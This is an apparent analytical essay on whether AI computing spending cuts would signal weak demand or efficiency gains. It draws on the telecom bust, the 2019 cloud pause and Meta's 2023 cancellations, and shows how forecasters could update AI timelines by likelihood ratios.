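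Evidence from older cloud computing is also inconclusive. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and about 0.5 from a more recent study. The earlier figure may be higher because customers then had many untried uses that would become worthwhile at a lower price.

In November, Kedrosky (2026) cited new OpenRouter data in *Chart of the Day* as evidence that spending on tokens had stopped growing and that elasticity was falling toward zero. If buyers hardly responded to price and the price they paid kept falling, spending should have shrunk. Flat spending therefore means either that the average price had stopped falling or that something other than price was still increasing use. Kedrosky also points out that OpenRouter is only part of the market and that its users are mostly developers who want the newest models.

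### Better models and new uses

Lower prices alone cannot explain the growth in use. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as many. A 17% annual decline would have lowered the average price paid by about 39% over that period, so the elasticity would have to be about 19 to account for the growth. Even with the 71% annual decline in the ability-adjusted price, it would have to be nearly 3, well above any of the estimates.

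Some of the growth came from OpenRouter attracting customers, but its token volume grew no faster than the total Google reports across all its products. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) puts Google's increase at 330-fold in two years. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cautions that such totals mostly measure computing effort. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before a one-line answer raises the total without answering more questions.

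Buyers seem to respond more to better models than to cheaper ones. Demirer and his co-authors found that the average price per token was fairly stable during 2025, while the median ability of the models people used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a benchmark index. Buyers got much of the efficiency gain as better answers at a similar price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving a model's price multiplies its market share by about 1.6, while a one-standard-deviation improvement in ability multiplies it by about 15.

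Model releases give some clues about which improvements bring new business. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, so in the short run most customers just switched. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, total use grew and use of other models fell little. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that developers built the cheapest capable models into many products and that total use then rose sharply. They call this some evidence of the Jevons paradox but don't claim to have shown causation.

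New uses add to demand even when prices don't change. Programming accounts for about half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, and AI agents may call a model many times to finish one job. A company that starts using agents because they have become reliable will buy many more tokens. If analysts attribute all of that growth to falling prices, they will overestimate the elasticity and expect too large a rebound from the next efficiency gain.

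The same problem affects spending data. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that among companies tracked by the payments firm Ramp, token use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold. These figures imply that the average price per token fell about 58%, although Tunguz puts the decline at 43%. Spending rose even as prices fell, but better models and new uses may have caused most of the increase.

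### Falling token prices and rising chip rents

Token prices fell again in autumn 2026, and investors wondered whether demand was weakening. Phillips (2026) wrote in *The AI boom has a new complication* that the decline raised questions about an AI boom that depended on "supposedly bottomless demand". A month later, Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rental prices had moved in opposite directions during the year.

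Greater efficiency can make tokens cheaper even while chips are scarce, because the price of a token depends on more than chip rent. It also depends on how many tokens each chip can produce, the seller's profit margin and which model people choose. If rent rises by 30% while each chip produces three times as many tokens, the computing cost per token falls by 57%.

Average token prices can also fall when users switch to cheaper models. Citadel Securities suggests this explains part of the recent decline in one widely used index, and argues that lower prices could still increase total demand for computing. If customers were losing interest in AI, chip rents should have fallen too, but CoreWeave and Oracle both reported higher prices for old chips. So far, the price changes look more like the result of efficiency during a shortage than a collapse in demand.

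Cheaper tokens may still disappoint investors. Dubach argues that token prices are falling about as fast as volume is growing, so cheaper AI alone won't produce the revenue to pay for the data centers. In the formula, this is an elasticity of about 1, so computing use holds steady although companies have planned for rapid growth. They would then need better models and new uses to fill the extra capacity.

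### When the rebound falls short

Demand for most things eventually reaches a limit. A company that already uses AI to check every invoice won't check each one ten more times just because checking has become cheaper. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models may not have such a limit, because they can always use more computing to search longer or make another round of corrections. That holds only as long as the extra computing improves the answer enough to justify its cost.

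Computing is often a small part of the cost of a job. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's argument to the use of AI for evaluating work, lists human review, the effort of integrating AI into existing systems, legal limits and lack of trust among the obstacles to a rebound. Suppose a task costs a company $100, of which $20 is AI and $80 is human review. A tenfold fall in the cost of AI lowers the total only to $82. Even if demand for the finished task has an elasticity of 1.3, the company does about 29% more tasks but uses only 13% as much computing as before. This could change if AI became reliable enough to need much less review.

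Sellers may also keep part of the saving. If the computing needed per task falls tenfold but the price falls only fivefold, an elasticity of 1.3 is no longer enough to produce the Jevons paradox. Buyers ask for about 8.1 times as many tasks, but each needs a tenth of the computing, so total computing use falls by 19%. Prices on OpenRouter after DeepSeek's release suggest that savings can be slow to reach customers of existing models.

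A chip shortage also hides the rebound. If every chip is already busy, buyers can't use more computing, however strongly they respond to price. Their competition for chips raises chip rental prices, which cancels part of the price cut from an efficiency gain. The same chips still do more work after the gain, so token use can rise rapidly while total computing grows only as fast as companies can install new hardware. Token counts from 2025 and 2026 therefore can't show how much computing customers would have bought without that limit.

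### What cheaper AI means for a forecast

Forecasters of AI capabilities need to count the efficiency gain as well as any fall in spending. In the model by Whitfill and his co-authors, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient while training spending and compute fall by about two thirds, to 0.32 of their old level, the product is still 3.2 times as large. The time horizon would then be about 1.7 times as long, by their estimate of how it responds to compute.

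If developers' demand for training compute had elasticity e, improving efficiency by a factor of g would multiply the product of efficiency and compute by g × g^(e − 1) = g^e. That is above 1 for any elasticity above zero, so an efficiency gain would raise ability even where the Jevons paradox failed. In practice, developers decide how much to train based on their rivals and funding, and no one has measured an elasticity for that choice.

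But forecasts already assume that algorithms will keep improving, so lower spending leaves a forecast unchanged only if efficiency has improved by more than the forecaster expected. Suppose a forecaster expects both compute and efficiency to triple in the next year, making their product nine times as large. If efficiency triples and companies respond by keeping compute flat, the product only triples. In the model by Whitfill and his co-authors, the time horizon would then grow half as fast that year. To stay on the original forecast with flat compute, efficiency would have to improve ninefold.

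DeepSeek's advance was probably less surprising than the comparison with Llama suggests. The earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 works out to about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an elevenfold gain would take a little over two and a half years. But Llama 3.1 405B used all of its parameters for every token, a less efficient design than V3's, and the leading closed developers didn't publish what their training runs cost. Some of them may already have been nearly as efficient as DeepSeek.

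Cutting compute after an efficiency gain could also slow later progress if it reduced the experiments developers need to find the next improvement.

If an efficiency gain caused a future spending cut, new models should keep improving on schedule, and people should keep using AI for more tasks while computing per task fell. Chip rents might also fall, so low rents alone wouldn't show that customers had lost interest. After the DeepSeek shock, forecasters didn't have to work out whether efficiency or lost interest had caused a spending cut, because no cut followed.

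## Earlier cuts in technology spending

US telecom companies reduced their capital spending by 60% in the two years after 2000. Cloud companies' spending dipped in early 2019, and in late 2022 Meta cancelled several data-center projects. Only the telecom cut was both deep and lasting. Some of the signs investors now watch appeared after that cut had begun.

### The telecom bust

A 1996 law opened the US phone market to more competition, and telecom companies began to build heavily. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, 2004) reports that capital spending by publicly traded telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002. Doms expected a modest recovery to just over $55 billion in 2003.

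Much of the money went into long-distance fiber-optic cable. US fiber routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. The number of long-haul companies serving Minneapolis rose from about five in 1990 to twenty. Each company wanted to finish its network before its rivals did, and extra strands cost little while the trench was open. Meanwhile, new equipment let each strand carry far more data, so the industry needed less of the fiber it was laying.

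Companies also expected far too much traffic. Many people in the industry repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, which would mean eight- to sixteenfold growth each year. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, found no hard data behind the claim and estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year. If a company built for eightfold annual growth and its traffic only doubled each year, it would use a quarter of its network after one year and a sixteenth after two.

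According to McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, telephone companies' spending on equipment and software in 2000 equaled almost 33% of the value of what they already had, the highest rate since 1948 and well above the usual 15–20%. McCarthy calculated that to justify the increase, their real profits would have had to grow by 8.7–10.1% a year instead of about 3.5%. The pullback that followed was demand-led even though demand was growing fast, because the companies had built for much faster growth.

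### The order of events

Investors turned against risky borrowers before telecom companies cut their spending. The table draws on the February and July 2001 editions of the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report to the Congress*, Doms, and an announcement by Cisco (2001), a leading maker of internet equipment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | Share prices slump, and the extra yield on junk bonds starts to climb sharply |
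| October–December 2000 | Companies sell far fewer junk bonds, but spending on telecom equipment still grows |
| January 2001 | The Federal Reserve cuts interest rates, and the extra yield on junk bonds falls by more than a percentage point |
| January–March 2001 | Spending on communications equipment drops sharply |
| April 2001 | Cisco warns that its quarterly revenue will fall about 30% and that it will take a $2.5 billion charge for excess inventory |
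| 2002 | Telecom companies' capital spending reaches its low of $49 billion |

Credit markets gave at least three or four months' warning of the drop in equipment spending. Economists at the Bank of England noticed the rise in junk-bond yields as it happened and asked whether a US downturn would follow, in *Interpreting Movements in High-Yield Corporate Bond Market Spreads*. But the extra yield on junk bonds had also jumped in the fall of 1998, and telecom spending then rose for two more years. The extra yield fell back in January 2001, just before equipment spending dropped. Institutional Investor's *What credit crunch* partly explains why that fall was misleading. Strong companies could borrow easily again in early 2001, but the risky loans that telecom start-ups relied on had not come back.

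Cisco's warning came after spending had started to fall. Its chief financial officer, Larry Carter, said demand had "consistently exceeded our expectations" through most of 2000, so the company had kept adding inventory. Companies that sell or rent out AI chips now report strong demand too. Cisco's experience is a reason for caution about those reports, because suppliers often can't tell from orders how fully customers use what they have bought.

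Official forecasts and statistics were also slow to show the downturn. In February 2001 the Federal Reserve wrote that an end to profitable technology investment "does not yet seem to be in sight". The Census Bureau later recorded a drop of only 7% in telecom capital spending for 2001, while the companies' own accounts showed a drop of 25%. Defaults were also mostly a late sign of the trouble. According to the Federal Reserve, 11% of junk bonds by value defaulted in the year to May 2001, up from less than 2% in 1998.

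### Internet traffic after the crash

Internet traffic kept growing throughout the bust. Estimates from the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies, given in *Internet traffic*, put US backbone traffic at 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month in 2000 and 80,000–140,000 in 2002. Traffic therefore quadrupled while telecom companies cut their capital spending by 60%. After 2002 it grew about 54% a year, reaching 450,000–800,000 terabytes a month by 2006. That growth was slower than before, though the bust may not have been the reason.

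Companies could carry the extra traffic because they had so much unused fiber. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, date the crash to when investors realized that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic. Investors in the fiber lost heavily, although the surplus gave internet users years of cheap capacity for growth.

Spending also fell more in the bust than the amount of equipment bought. According to the official figures that Doms uses, US businesses spent 23% less on computers in 2001, but computer prices fell by about 21%, so the amount of computing they bought fell by only 3.5%. In 2002, that amount rose by 23%. Official prices for communications equipment fell by only about 4% in 2001, so lower prices did much less to offset the cut in spending. AI chips could resemble either case, depending on how fast their performance per dollar improves.

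### The cloud pause of 2019

The 2019 dip was much milder. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, tracks the capital spending of twenty large cloud and internet companies. Their total rose 43% in 2018 to almost $120 billion, including more than $32 billion in the last quarter, Capacity Media reported. Synergy's *Hyperscale Operator Capex Takes a Breather in Q1* (2019) put first-quarter spending at just over $26 billion, nearly a fifth less than in the previous quarter. Lightwave's *How concerning is the Q1 2019 decline in cloud companies’ spending?* (2019) describes analysts asking whether the drop was an aberration or the start of a trend.

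Spending in the first quarter of 2019 was about 10% lower than a year earlier, mostly because Google had bought $2.4 billion of Manhattan real estate in the first quarter of 2018. Excluding that purchase, spending fell 2%.

Spending recovered to more than $28 billion in the second quarter but was still 2% lower than a year earlier. Synergy Research Group's *A Steep Q2 Decline in China Prevents Hyperscale Operator Capex Growth* (2019) attributes the decline to Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Baidu. Chinese companies' spending fell 37%, while other companies' spending rose 4% and that of the five biggest spenders rose 7%. Synergy saw the Chinese cuts as short-term cost control, since those companies' revenues were still growing quickly.

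In CRN's *Large-Scale Data Center Spending Pauses In Q1 2019*, John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, said that the 2018 growth rates were "not sustainable" but that spending would keep rising. Spending did rise, and in 2024 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone spent about $250 billion, twice what all twenty companies had spent in 2018.

The big cloud companies mostly paid for data centers with their own cash, so credit markets were unlikely to give much warning of the pause. Spending figures without the Manhattan purchase, together with the next quarter's country-by-country figures, gave little reason to expect a long slump.

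### Meta's cancelled data centers

On February 1, 2023, Meta (2023) cut its capital-spending forecast for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion, a reduction of 11% at the midpoint. It also disclosed that it had cancelled "multiple data center projects" in the previous quarter and written off $1.34 billion of data-center assets. The new forecast meant roughly flat spending, after a 66% rise to $32 billion in 2022.

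Meta's business weakened before it cancelled data-center projects, and it lowered its spending guidance last. Its revenue fell 1% in 2022, its operating profit fell 38%, and in November it announced about 11,000 layoffs. Neither its spending nor its debt was an early sign of the cuts. In the quarter when it was cancelling data centers, it spent 66% more than a year earlier, and it had $9.9 billion in long-term debt and $40.7 billion in cash and securities.

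Meta and TD Cowen explained Meta's data-center cancellations differently, but neither explanation involves giving up on AI. Meta said it was switching to a cheaper design that could handle both AI and other work. Companies would rather announce a redesign than a cutback, and Meta clearly wanted to save money, since Mark Zuckerberg had named 2023 the "Year of Efficiency". Broadband Breakfast reported that TD Cowen compared Microsoft's 2025 cancellations with Meta's and linked Meta's to an abandoned $4 billion metaverse program.

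Meta's later spending also fits a redesign. In early 2024 Meta forecast spending of $30–37 billion for the year, citing its growing need for AI capacity and planning more servers and more construction at sites using the new design. In 2025 it spent about $72 billion. Meta may have increased spending partly because it changed its mind as AI took off in 2023, so the increase doesn't prove what it intended when it cancelled the projects. The redesign probably also delayed Meta, which was still ramping up construction of the new sites a year after it had dropped the old ones.

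### Early and late signals

The earliest warning of a cut depended on how a company paid for its projects. Telecom start-ups relied on borrowed money, so trouble showed up first in the bond market. Meta funded its projects from profits, so falling profits were the better warning. By the same reasoning, bond yields should be more useful for judging neoclouds, and advertising and cloud revenue for judging hyperscalers.

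Reported spending was a poor predictor in both cases because it was still growing in the last quarter before it fell. The record spending of autumn 2026 is therefore little reassurance about 2028. Cisco and Meta also lowered their guidance only after the damage had begun, although Meta's new forecast still gave investors some information about the year ahead.

The most useful early measure in the telecom boom would have been traffic as a share of capacity, but reliable traffic figures were scarce, and many investors relied on the myth about traffic growth instead. For AI, the nearest equivalents are rental prices for chips and the number of finished data centers that sit empty.

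### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI companies have no spare capacity comparable to the fiber left unused after the telecom bust. Microsoft and CoreWeave both reported in late 2026 that they couldn't meet demand, so a cut in spending would restrict AI much sooner than the bust restricted the internet.

If AI spending fell as telecom spending did, to 25% below its starting level in the first year and 60% below it in the second, installed computing would still grow by about 59% in the first year and 26% in the second. This assumes that installed computing had been doubling every nine months, that each dollar buys 30% more computing each year, and that no one retires any chips. Installed computing would double over the two years instead of growing more than sixfold, which would leave the industry about fifteen months behind its old path.

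A shortage today doesn't rule out a glut later. If demand for AI computing only doubled each year while capacity kept doubling every nine months, the share of chips in use would fall from 100% now to about 63% in two years. Telecom companies got into trouble this way when their networks grew faster than demand, even though demand was growing quickly.

The borrowers are also different. Telecom companies owed $650 billion during the shakeout, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, and many of them had little income from older businesses. Hyperscalers own most AI computing and have large profits from other businesses, which should make a forced collapse less likely, but they could still choose to spend less. Doms divides the telecom industry into five kinds of company, and all five, including the established local phone companies, made sizable cuts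 between 2000 and 2002. The new local phone companies cut spending by nearly 80%.

Chips also age much faster than fiber. Fiber could sit unused for years and still be useful when traffic grew, while Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years. The owners of idle AI chips would therefore have much less time to find customers before the chips became obsolete. If companies stopped buying chips, though, total computing capacity would hold steady at first, because after years of doubling every nine months, only about 2.5% of it would be in chips more than four years old. The large losses would come several years later, when the chips bought during the boom wore out at around the same time.

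### Why three cases don't give a rate

One of these three pullbacks became a deep slump, but three cases remembered for a drop or apparent drop in spending can't give reliable odds for the next one. A fair count would also include false alarms, such as the junk-bond scare of 1998, and forgotten dips, such as the marked decline in cloud spending that Lightwave mentions at the end of 2011.

The cases also differ too much to treat as repeated trials. One was a two-year collapse across an industry, another a dip of a few quarters among twenty companies, and the third a single company's change of plan. Even if the three cases were comparable and chosen at random, with one slump among them, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate of slumps would run from about 1% to 91%.

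## How far a spending signal should move a forecast

There is no reliable rate of past pullbacks, so a forecaster has to start from a judgment and revise it as news arrives. Most single reports about leases or bond prices justify moving an AI timeline by a few days to a couple of months. If several hyperscalers cut spending at once while chip rents were falling and finished data centers stood empty, that could justify moving it by a year or more.

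### Updating by likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To use one, a forecaster first writes the chance of the hypothesis as odds. A 10% chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster sees a 10% chance that the hyperscalers as a group will have a demand-led pullback within a year. An analyst then reports that one of them has cancelled some leases. Companies drop leases for many reasons, so the forecaster guesses that such a report has a 40% chance of appearing in a year without a pullback and an 80% chance in a year with one. Because the report is twice as likely in a year with a pullback, it doubles the odds of one from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

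Later the forecaster learns that rivals have taken over the abandoned capacity. Landlords would struggle to find new tenants during a pullback, so this news might be only 0.3 times as likely with one as without one. The odds of a pullback fall to 0.6 to 9, a chance of about 6%.

That is lower than the 10% the forecaster started with, despite the cancellation, because the takeover shows that other companies wanted more capacity than they had. A forecaster who thinks rivals would take over good sites even in a slump should use a ratio closer to 1 for the takeover, which would give a forecast nearer to 18%.

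The lease report raised the probability of a pullback by about eight percentage points. If a pullback would delay very capable AI by two years, that adds 0.08 × 24 months, or about two months, to the expected delay. The two-year figure is also a guess. It is longer than the fifteen months by which a telecom-sized cut would delay installed computing, and shorter than the longest delays in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. After the takeover news, the expected date is about a month earlier than it was before either report.

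These are changes in an average. Even after the lease report, the forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that no pullback happens.

Nobody can measure the ratio precisely, so it helps to try several. The table starts from the same 10% chance and two-year delay.

| Likelihood ratio | New chance of a pullback | Later expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12% | about two weeks |
| 2 | 18% | about two months |
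| 4 | 31% | about five months |
| 20 | 69% | about fourteen months |

Lower spending plans at several hyperscalers, together with falling rents and empty buildings, might justify a ratio of 20, but one company's cancelled leases hardly could. In its notes on a betting question about an AI bust, CryptoSlate similarly expects a synchronized slowdown in spending or revenue growth to matter more than news from a single company (*AI bubble burst in 2026?*, 2026).

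Some dramatic news deserves a ratio of about 1. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026 over revelations about his private life. The company's shares jumped 33% when it reinstated him eleven days later, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors* (2026). That jump was about twice the DeepSeek fall in percentage terms, but it had no obvious connection to demand for chips.

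Quiet periods are evidence too. With the 80% and 40% chances in the example, a year without a report of cancelled leases is one third as likely if a pullback is coming as if it isn't (20% versus 60%), which lowers the chance of a pullback from 10% to just under 4%. A forecaster who lengthens a timeline after every bad report but never shortens it during quiet periods will drift toward later dates for no good reason.

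### Why copied reports count once

A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if each ratio measures what the new evidence adds to the earlier evidence. Suppose five news stories report the same analyst note, and a reader gives each story a ratio of 2. The combined ratio is 32, which raises the chance of a pullback from 10% to 78%. But once the note is public, the other four stories will probably appear whether or not demand is weak. Each of those four should therefore get a ratio of about 1, which leaves the chance of a pullback at about 18%.

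A second investigation with its own sources is stronger evidence than a copied story, but it mostly confirms that the company canceled the leases. If a forecaster would assign a likelihood ratio of 2.5 to a cancellation known for certain, no number of confirmations can raise the chance of a pullback above 22%. To raise it further, the forecaster needs evidence about something else, such as whether the landlords found new tenants.

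Shared sources are easy to miss. For example, two brokers may have called the same landlords. CoreWeave's bond yield, its share price and the cost of insuring its debt all moved sharply in October 2026, but they mostly measured how nervous the same kinds of investors were about one company. It is safer to ask who observed what and give each observation one ratio, however many articles mention it.

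### Questions that separate the causes

The example covers only whether demand is weak. Five questions can help distinguish weak demand from the other four causes of lower spending. The table lists the answers that would suggest each cause.

| Cause | Who cancelled, and at what stage? | Did someone else take the capacity? | Are rental prices and use falling? | Did total spending change? | Was power available? |
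|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | Several large buyers, including from signed leases | No | Both are falling | It falls at several companies, including in plans for next year | Yes, and finished buildings stand empty |
| Blocked supply | The tenant of a late site, or a local government before construction | Not until the site has power | No, rents are high because chips are scarce | Some of it slips into a later period | No |
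| Costly credit | A neocloud or developer that hasn't secured its loans | Yes, if a richer company wants it | No | It falls at weak borrowers and holds up at rich ones | Yes |
| Greater efficiency | A buyer that needs fewer chips, often by letting old rentals end | Perhaps, at a lower rent | Rents may fall, but people use AI for more tasks | It may fall while models keep improving | Yes |
| Deliberate restraint | Leading AI developers, after an agreement or a new law | Yes, unless the limits also bind rivals | Customers' use holds up | It falls if the limits reduce the need for chips | Yes |

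The table leaves out one common explanation, that a company has lost work to a competitor, as Microsoft did when OpenAI moved work to Oracle.

The best first question about a cancelled lease is probably whether someone else took the capacity, because the answer distinguishes a change at one company from a change in the market. Trade publications often report a new tenant, but it may take months to find out. A forecaster can usually wait, because a lease cancelled today will have little effect on what AI can do within the next year.

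An empty data-center site is poor evidence of weak demand if the site has no power. At Loughton, for example, a forecaster would have to check whether the site has power before drawing conclusions about demand from an empty site.

Chip rental prices are most useful for telling expensive credit from weak demand, since a neocloud may have trouble borrowing in either case. If old chips still rent at high prices, as CoreWeave reported in autumn 2026, demand hasn't fallen yet. Falling rents are harder to interpret because they could also result from many new data centers opening at once. A forecaster then needs to know whether people are using AI for more tasks.

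The answers also overlap, because a glut both lowers rents and makes tenants hard to find. Giving each answer a full likelihood ratio would repeat the mistake of counting one analyst note five times.

### How much forecasters rely on investment

The biggest changes to published timelines in late 2026 came from evidence about AI research. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the single most important reason for their November update. They estimate that it implies AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

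They then projected several trends forward to estimate when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. The trend in AI's research taste, roughly its judgment about which research is worth doing, gives July or September 2027. The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and the trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. None of these trends measures spending. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that many other people revised their forecasts because of the METR report.

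The group treats a slowdown in compute as a reason for longer timelines. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with AI 2027, the group's scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

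In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue to the group's evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they use it as one way to estimate how far AI is from automating software engineers' work, though they prefer to use the speedup that engineers get from AI. Revenue is better than capital spending for this purpose because customers pay for what AI can do for them now, while companies build data centers for what they hope AI will do later.

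In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil says the main difference between them is whether AI can keep speeding up its own research with a fixed pool of chips, and thinks there is a 10–20% chance of that happening in the next three years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also calls this the key question for an intelligence explosion. Davidson sees the METR report as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once AI has automated AI research.

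The same spending cut should therefore move these forecasts by different amounts. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that very capable AI will arrive before a cut could affect the chip supply should halve the example's two-month shift to one month. If Erdil is right, more of the remaining progress will have to come from additional chips, so a lasting fall in compute growth would matter more, though a short pause would still be a small part of a wait until 2040.

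Spending may also have contributed more to the recent acceleration than the November forecasts assume. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but did not rule out experimental compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model in which doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps researchers no more than before.

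Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as some analyses of the METR report have assumed. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to use its latest models instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30%. Tadepalli calculates that this implies research labor is about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10–1.12 times as fast.

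Multiplying that by the 1.24 from extra experiments gives a little under 1.4, near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be higher than the survey implies. The argument about experimental compute is also based on Anthropic's incentives, since no public figures show how many chips it gave to experiments, and new chips take most of a year to arrive. But if Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage in 2027 would slow AI research more than the AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest.

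### Forecasts of the spending itself

Forecasting questions can show how surprising a spending figure is, though some are unreliable. *Google, Amazon, Meta & Microsoft Total Capex for 2027* is a thinly traded question on the prediction market Manifold. In February 2026, its traders gave a 23% chance to a total of $800 billion or more and a 51% chance to $600–800 billion. The question's notes cite RBC Wealth Management's estimate of $637 billion for 2027, barely more than RBC expected for 2026.

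By October the four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thought a trillion dollars likely for 2027. The comparison is rough, because the Manifold question generally leaves out finance leases. Even so, a total of $750 billion in 2027 would have looked strong to most of those traders in February and would now look like a sudden stop in growth. The ratio for any spending figure depends on what the forecaster expected beforehand.

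FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) asks whether one will happen by the end of 2026. In mid-August it found no sign of a broad pullback. Spending by the biggest companies had risen from about $131.6 billion in the first quarter to $171.2 billion in the second. The deadline makes the question less useful for forecasting AI timelines, because companies had committed much of their 2026 spending long before August. A question about plans for 2028 would be harder to answer but more informative about AI progress after 2027.

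### If companies slow down on purpose

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies proposed limits on their industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree to limit how far AI exceeds human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

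If companies adopted such limits and bought fewer chips as a result, spending would fall even though AI had not reached any technical limit. A forecaster who took the drop as a sign that AI had stalled could have it backwards. Lifland and his co-authors, for instance, want companies to pause or slow down because they think AI is about to take over AI research.

It helps to keep two forecasts, one for a world in which companies slow down on purpose and one for a world in which they don't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of very capable AI by 2029 without a deliberate slowdown and 30% with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 20%, the overall forecast is 54%. If new legislation raises that chance to 50%, the overall forecast falls to 45%. The two forecasts stay at 60% and 30%, because the legislation is not evidence about what the technology can do.

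Restraint by AI developers might not show up in spending at all. In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, argued that AI developers should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Companies could do that and keep building data centers at the same pace. The chips would also have plenty of use during Amodei's waiting period, since cloud companies say they can't meet demand from paying customers. If each generation of models took six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days could extend that to eight or nine months without changing capital spending.

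A company with too few customers might also describe a cutback as restraint. The order of events would help distinguish restraint from weak demand. Real restraint should begin with a commitment that outsiders can check, and customers should keep using existing models as much as before. If use and rents had been falling for several months before the company announced its safety concerns, weak demand would be the better explanation.

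### Whether record spending supports short timelines

If a surprising fall in spending lengthens a timeline, a surprising rise should shorten it. AI company leaders have seen models that outsiders haven't, so their willingness to spend might be evidence of how close very capable AI is. But they also have other reasons to spend so much.

One reason companies spend is rivalry. In February 2026, the four largest companies planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) described the money as "all in pursuit of dominance" in a young market. A company that fears losing its customers to a competitor has to build, regardless of when, or whether, it expects AI to replace researchers.

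Ordinary product demand can also explain the spending. Amazon told investors in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that customers who invest in AI also buy more of its ordinary computing and storage. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they discuss their results, and the October count was zero for both Amazon and Google. Executives may avoid the word because it alarms investors, but the plans they described make sense without expecting superintelligence.

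Investors could also be mistaken. US telecom companies spent a record amount in 2000, just before their spending collapsed.

Record spending is likely whether or not very capable AI is near. For example, a forecaster might give it a 90% chance if such AI arrives by 2030 and a 75% chance if it doesn't. The ratio of those chances is 1.2, so seeing record spending would raise a 40% forecast of such AI by 2030 to about 44%.

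Spending also causes progress, even in a bubble, because chips train models equally well whatever the motive for buying them. But a forecast should already include expected spending, so only unexpected spending should change it. Between February and October, the four companies' plans for 2026 rose by about 12%, from $650 billion to about $730 billion. If the whole industry had bought 12% more computing than planned, its total capacity at the end of the year would be about 7% higher, or about four weeks ahead of schedule, assuming that capacity was otherwise doubling every nine months.

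The real gain was probably smaller, because some of the extra money went to higher prices. Forecasts for 2027 also include higher prices. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend more than $1.5 trillion that year, 60% more than in 2026. It had previously expected growth of 50%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists higher equipment costs among the reasons for the large total. If those costs explained the whole revision, the companies would pay about 7% more for the same computing.

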